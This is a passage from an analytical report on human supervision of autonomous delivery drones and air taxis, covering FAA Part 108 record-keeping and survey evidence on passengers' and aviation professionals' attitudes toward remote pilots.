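If the storm in the earlier example reached 20 drones at once, a single coordinator could deal with only three of them in time. Under Part 108, the company would be responsible for this, so it would have good reason to let software divert the drones or to provide a single command for the whole fleet. Requiring one pilot per drone would keep drones from waiting for attention, but the cost of 20 pilots would probably end the delivery service.

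A regulator could learn a lot from what companies do in such storms. Under Part 108, companies would have to report unplanned and precautionary landings, lost communications and each drone's flight hours, according to the FAA. These reports would fill several gaps in the figures companies now publish and let the FAA calculate rates per flight hour. Companies would also have to record the path of every flight and the staff assigned to it.

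The FAA's list does not include who or what ordered a change of course. The records could show that a drone landed early and which coordinator was on duty, but not whether the coordinator had any part in the landing. Adding the origin of each command to the flight record should take little work. After a year of storms, the FAA could compare the diversions that coordinators ordered with those the software started itself, and adjust the permitted number of drones per person accordingly.

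## What passengers and aviation professionals say about removing the human

An air taxi company may get permission to fly without a pilot on board and still attract few passengers. If a supervisor on the ground made people willing to fly, the company would benefit even if that supervisor never prevented an accident. Most of the evidence on willingness to fly comes from surveys of potential passengers. It is of little use for understanding reactions to parcel drones, because people who live under a delivery route can't avoid the service by refusing to buy a ticket.

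### How much willingness a remote pilot restores

To measure the effect of a remote pilot, researchers need people's reactions to three versions of a flight: one with a pilot on board, one with a pilot on the ground, and one with no pilot. Then

*share restored = (willingness with remote pilot − willingness with no pilot) ÷ (willingness with pilot on board − willingness with no pilot)*

A share of 0 means people are no more willing to fly with a remote pilot than with no pilot, and a share of 1 means they are as willing to fly with a remote pilot as with one in the cockpit.

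Rice, Kraemer and colleagues (2014), in *Passengers from India and the United States Have Differential Opinions*, surveyed 104 Americans and 97 Indians online. Participants imagined an airline flight between two cities with a pilot in the cockpit, a pilot flying by remote control from a ground station, or an autopilot that no human could interfere with. They rated their comfort, trust and willingness to fly from −3 to +3. Both nationalities gave the pilot in the cockpit a positive score and the other two negative scores. Remote control and full autonomy scored almost the same, so having a pilot on the ground restored almost none of the approval lost by removing the pilot from the cockpit.

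Everyone in that study rated all three versions, so participants may have rated the remote pilot lower because they were comparing it with the pilot in the cockpit. Chancey and Politowicz (2020), in *Public Trust and Acceptance for Concepts of Remotely Operated Urban Air Mobility*, avoided this by giving each of 200 Americans only one of five descriptions of an air taxi. Participants rated their trust in the pilot or operator and their intention to use the service on scales from 1 to 100.

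| Role described | What the person does | Trust in the person | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-board pilot | Is entirely responsible for operating the aircraft | 67.7 | 55.6 |
| Remote-control pilot | Does the same from the ground | 57.4 | 46.7 |
| Dedicated remote operator | Operates one aircraft with help from automation | 61.5 | 56.6 |
| Remote operator | Monitors many aircraft and can take over in an emergency | 60.6 | 53.0 |
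| System manager | Monitors many aircraft and only sends updates, such as weather | 62.1 | 48.7 |

Every description kept a person in some role. If the system manager is treated as the no-pilot case, the remote operator restored about 60 per cent of the lost intention, the dedicated operator restored more than all of it, and the remote-control pilot reduced intention further. These shares mean very little, because the whole loss was only about seven points and the standard error of the difference between two groups was about 7.6. With 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Reliably detecting a supervisor who restored half the loss would take more than 1,500 people per group.

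The clearest result was that participants trusted a remote-control pilot less than one on board. In the statistical model, this lower trust accounted for a 13-point drop in intention. Participants may have disliked the idea of somebody flying an air taxi by remote control without automation. Rice and colleagues also asked about remote control, which isn't the job most air taxi companies have in mind, so their result may underestimate the value of a supervisor who watches while a computer flies.

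A parachute seems to reassure people more than a remote pilot does. Ward (2020), in *Safety Systems, Culture, and Passengers' Willingness to Fly in Autonomous Air Taxis*, varied whether an air taxi had an automatic parachute and whether a remote pilot system was available. People were more willing to fly with the parachute. The journal version by Ward, Winter and colleagues (2021), *Safety systems, culture, and willingness to fly in autonomous air taxis*, reported this effect among Americans but not Indians. A review by Papenfuss, Stolz and colleagues (2023), *Experiencing Urban Air Mobility*, reported that intentions were similar whether the air taxi was remotely operated or autonomous. A plausible explanation is that passengers can picture what a parachute would do for them much more easily than what a remote pilot would do.

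AEROSPACE's *Remote pilots and 'shared fates'* points out that a remote pilot does not share the passengers' fate in a crash, which may also matter to them. Rice and Winter (2015), in *Which Passenger Emotions Mediate the Relationship Between Type of Pilot Configuration*, found that anger, fear and happiness helped explain why willingness to fly depended on who was flying and from where.

Reading about a remote pilot probably restores little of the willingness to fly that passengers lose when there is no pilot on board, but the evidence is too weak to rule out a substantial effect.

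### Seeing and hearing the supervisor

Passengers might value a supervisor more if they could see or talk to one. *Evaluating and Enhancing User Trust in Urban Air Mobility Autonomous Passenger Systems* (Johnson, 2025) tested cabin displays in simulated flights. The 40 participants flew first without a display and then with one of four: information only, information with a remote pilot's voice, video of a professionally dressed remote pilot, or video of a casually dressed one. People who saw the professionally dressed pilot reported significantly higher trust in the aircraft and understood the flight better.

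Each display had only about ten users, so the effect could be much smaller in a larger trial. If the effect is real, it is a reason to doubt that passengers' trust is a good measure of safety, because a neat uniform does not help a supervisor notice a failing motor.

Even a pilot on board may only slightly increase passengers' willingness to fly. In *Ready for take-off?*, Janotta and Hogreve (2024) gave 261 people a virtual-reality flight, either with a supervising pilot in the cabin or with no supervision. The pilot increased trust modestly (standardised coefficient 0.20). Multiplying the coefficients along each path in their model gives an effect of only about 0.09 on intention to use the service. A remote supervisor would presumably have less influence than one in the cabin. In a second study, which used an online video, supervision mattered more to people who dislike risk.

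A human presence may matter most when something goes wrong. Papenfuss and colleagues simulated air taxi flights over Hamburg for 30 people, in a cabin mock-up with a virtual view outside. On normal flights, a flight attendant made no significant difference to how comfortable passengers felt. On another flight, passengers learned that their landing site had closed, either from the attendant or over a voice link from the ground. The researchers concluded that contact with crew could reduce stress in such situations, although with so small a sample they could detect only large effects.

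In the scenario, a remote pilot was in command, but some participants thought the flight was already autonomous. Off-board supervision can't reassure passengers who don't know about it.

### What professionals object to

*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports a survey by EASA, the European aviation regulator, of 231 aviation professionals who work with AI or are affected by it. They read eight hypothetical cases and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7. The overall average was 4.4, slightly above the midpoint. The survey closed in January 2024, so it predates much of today's AI.

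The respondents objected most to an AI system that replaced them in air traffic control, and their comfort with it scored lowest, at 3.62. They were convinced that they would lose their skills and be unable to recover the situation by hand if the system failed. Bainbridge had made the same argument about industrial plants four decades earlier. The next lowest score was for AI that monitored a pilot's physiological data to assess workload, which many saw as an invasion of privacy or a threat to their jobs.

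By contrast, teaming with an AI system in air traffic control scored 4.71, the second-highest result. Respondents were less accepting of software that could take over during a difficult landing and start a go-around, which averaged 4.27. The Watchkeeper at West Wales had begun a go-around by itself, and its crew then cut the engine.

Of the 231 respondents, 171 rejected at least one case. That count would include somebody who accepted seven cases and rejected one, so it doesn't mean that three quarters rejected AI in aviation. Of the reasons they gave, 30 per cent were about the AI system itself, including its performance, and 28 per cent were about its effects on people. Another 11 per cent were about data, and 6 per cent specifically about threats to aviation safety.

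*Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025), a separate study at Kingston University London, surveyed airline passengers and pilots. Of the 15 pilots, 14 agreed that automation had improved safety, but 12 opposed removing pilots from the cockpit entirely. One wrote that doing so "removes the conscience of the flight". About 70 per cent saw pilotless aircraft as a long-term threat to their employment, so they had a personal stake in the question. But 40 per cent expected new jobs, such as supervising flights remotely.

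In *Collegiate Pilots' Willingness to Pilot an Aircraft in UAS Integrated Airspace*, Ozyurek asked student pilots how willing they were to fly near remotely piloted and fully autonomous aircraft. According to AVweb's *Study Finds Collegiate Pilots Neutral on UAS Autonomy*, their willingness did not differ significantly between the two, but the sample was too small for some comparisons and the scenarios kept the two kinds of traffic apart. AVweb also describes a 2022 study in which professional pilots were more willing to fly near highly automated air taxis when the taxis had a pilot on board.

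None of these surveys asked working supervisors whether their job was necessary. The closest evidence is from NASA's remote pilots, who wanted the authority to stop a bad automatic manoeuvre. A survey of delivery pilots could ask how often they had changed an outcome in the past month and what they thought would have happened otherwise. Their answers would be biased, but the operator could check them against flight records.

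### Reassurance and blame

A supervisor can be valuable for preventing harm, or for reassuring passengers and giving the public somebody to hold responsible. The earlier calculation of a supervisor's value included only the harm prevented.

A supervisor could cover their own wage just by reassuring passengers. Suppose a supervisor costs $60 an hour and watches three air taxis. If their presence persuades two more people an hour to buy a $50 ticket, it brings in an extra $100, even if they never rescue anyone. The ticket price is plausible, since Papenfuss and colleagues cite a virtual-reality study in which people were willing to pay €47 on average.

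A larger fleet can make a supervisor less useful for safety without making them less reassuring to passengers. A supervisor watching 30 air taxis is less likely to notice a problem in time than one watching three, but can still appear in a welcome video on every screen. A company that employs supervisors mainly to reassure passengers therefore has a reason to spend money on uniforms and cameras, and to keep giving each supervisor more aircraft as long as passengers don't notice.

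This could mislead passengers, who may see a pilot on the screen and assume that the pilot is watching their flight and could save it. Reassurance can be honest and do some good without making the aircraft safer, as when a flight attendant calms a nervous passenger during turbulence. But passengers should know how many aircraft the supervisor is monitoring and what the supervisor can do in an emergency. The company may lose few customers by telling them. In Chancey and Politowicz's study, people who read that the operator monitored many aircraft had an average intention of 53.0, compared with 56.6 for an operator with one, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

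Supervisors may also become scapegoats. If an alert sounds for six seconds while a supervisor is helping another aircraft, and the unattended one crashes, an investigator can truthfully report that the supervisor failed to respond. Blaming the supervisor would satisfy the wish to hold somebody responsible, but it would draw attention away from the manager who assigned too many aircraft and the engineer who designed the alert, and the next supervisor would have the same six seconds to respond.

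When a human teams with AI, the professionals in EASA's survey placed responsibility first on the organisation that deployed the system (34 per cent) and last on the human user (13 per cent). For accountability, the figures were 39 and 6 per cent. Many respondents might be that user one day, so they had an interest in this answer, but it is also sensible. The organisation chooses the software and the staffing, and can change both after an accident. A supervisor should be answerable for ignoring a clear warning when there was time to act, but not for failing to do something that no competent person with the same workload could have done.

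### Answers that change with the question

Most respondents have never flown in an aircraft without a pilot on board, so they are predicting how they would feel about something they can only imagine. Small changes to the question can alter the prediction enormously. In the Kingston survey, 23 per cent of 312 passengers said they would definitely or probably board a pilotless aircraft. When the question specified a better safety record than human-operated aircraft, 78 per cent were likely or highly likely to consider it. (The survey was also heavily skewed towards the young, with 93 per cent of passengers aged 18 to 34.)

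People's willingness to fly in an autonomous aircraft also depends on the time frame. *Public not so scared of autonomous aircraft* (Creedy, 2019) reports a 2019 survey of more than 22,000 people by the software company Ansys, in which 70 per cent were willing to do so during their lifetime, but 58 per cent within the next decade. People can also approve of a service they don't want to use. Papenfuss and colleagues cite a study of five European regions in which 83 per cent of respondents had a positive attitude to passenger drones, yet 51 per cent would not or would rather not use an air taxi.

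Some surveys don't clearly distinguish planes flown from the ground from planes that fly themselves. In 2017 the bank UBS surveyed 8,000 air passengers, and Fortune (2017) reported that 54 per cent would refuse to board a "remote-controlled" plane, even with cheaper tickets. *Could pilotless planes be the future of aviation?* reported from the same research that only 17 per cent would board a plane with "no one on board to fly it". These figures don't show whether having a pilot on the ground affected passengers' willingness to board.

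Real customers would also weigh having a supervisor against the price and the time saved. *Exclusive and Shared Electric Flying Taxis* (2026) reviews a Jakarta survey in which travel time and cost were among the strongest influences on willingness to use flying taxis. Some people who reject a remote pilot in a questionnaire might accept one to avoid an hour in traffic. Others might like the idea but not enough to pay an extra $5 for it.

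Familiarity could make attitudes more positive or more negative. Most participants in the Hamburg simulation became more positive about air taxis. But AVweb's *Research* reported that its readers, who follow aviation closely, were less willing than other respondents to fly in an airliner with no pilot. *The Innovation Effect* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people feared fully autonomous technology more when it was familiar than when it was highly futuristic. People may therefore find a pilotless aircraft less frightening when they answer a questionnaire than when they are about to board one.

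Bookings would be better evidence of whether passengers value a supervisor. An air taxi operator could show half of its customers a booking page that introduces the supervisor and states how many aircraft they watch, and the other half a page that mentions only the automation and the parachute. If both groups bought tickets at the same rate, preventing harm would have to justify the supervisor's wage.
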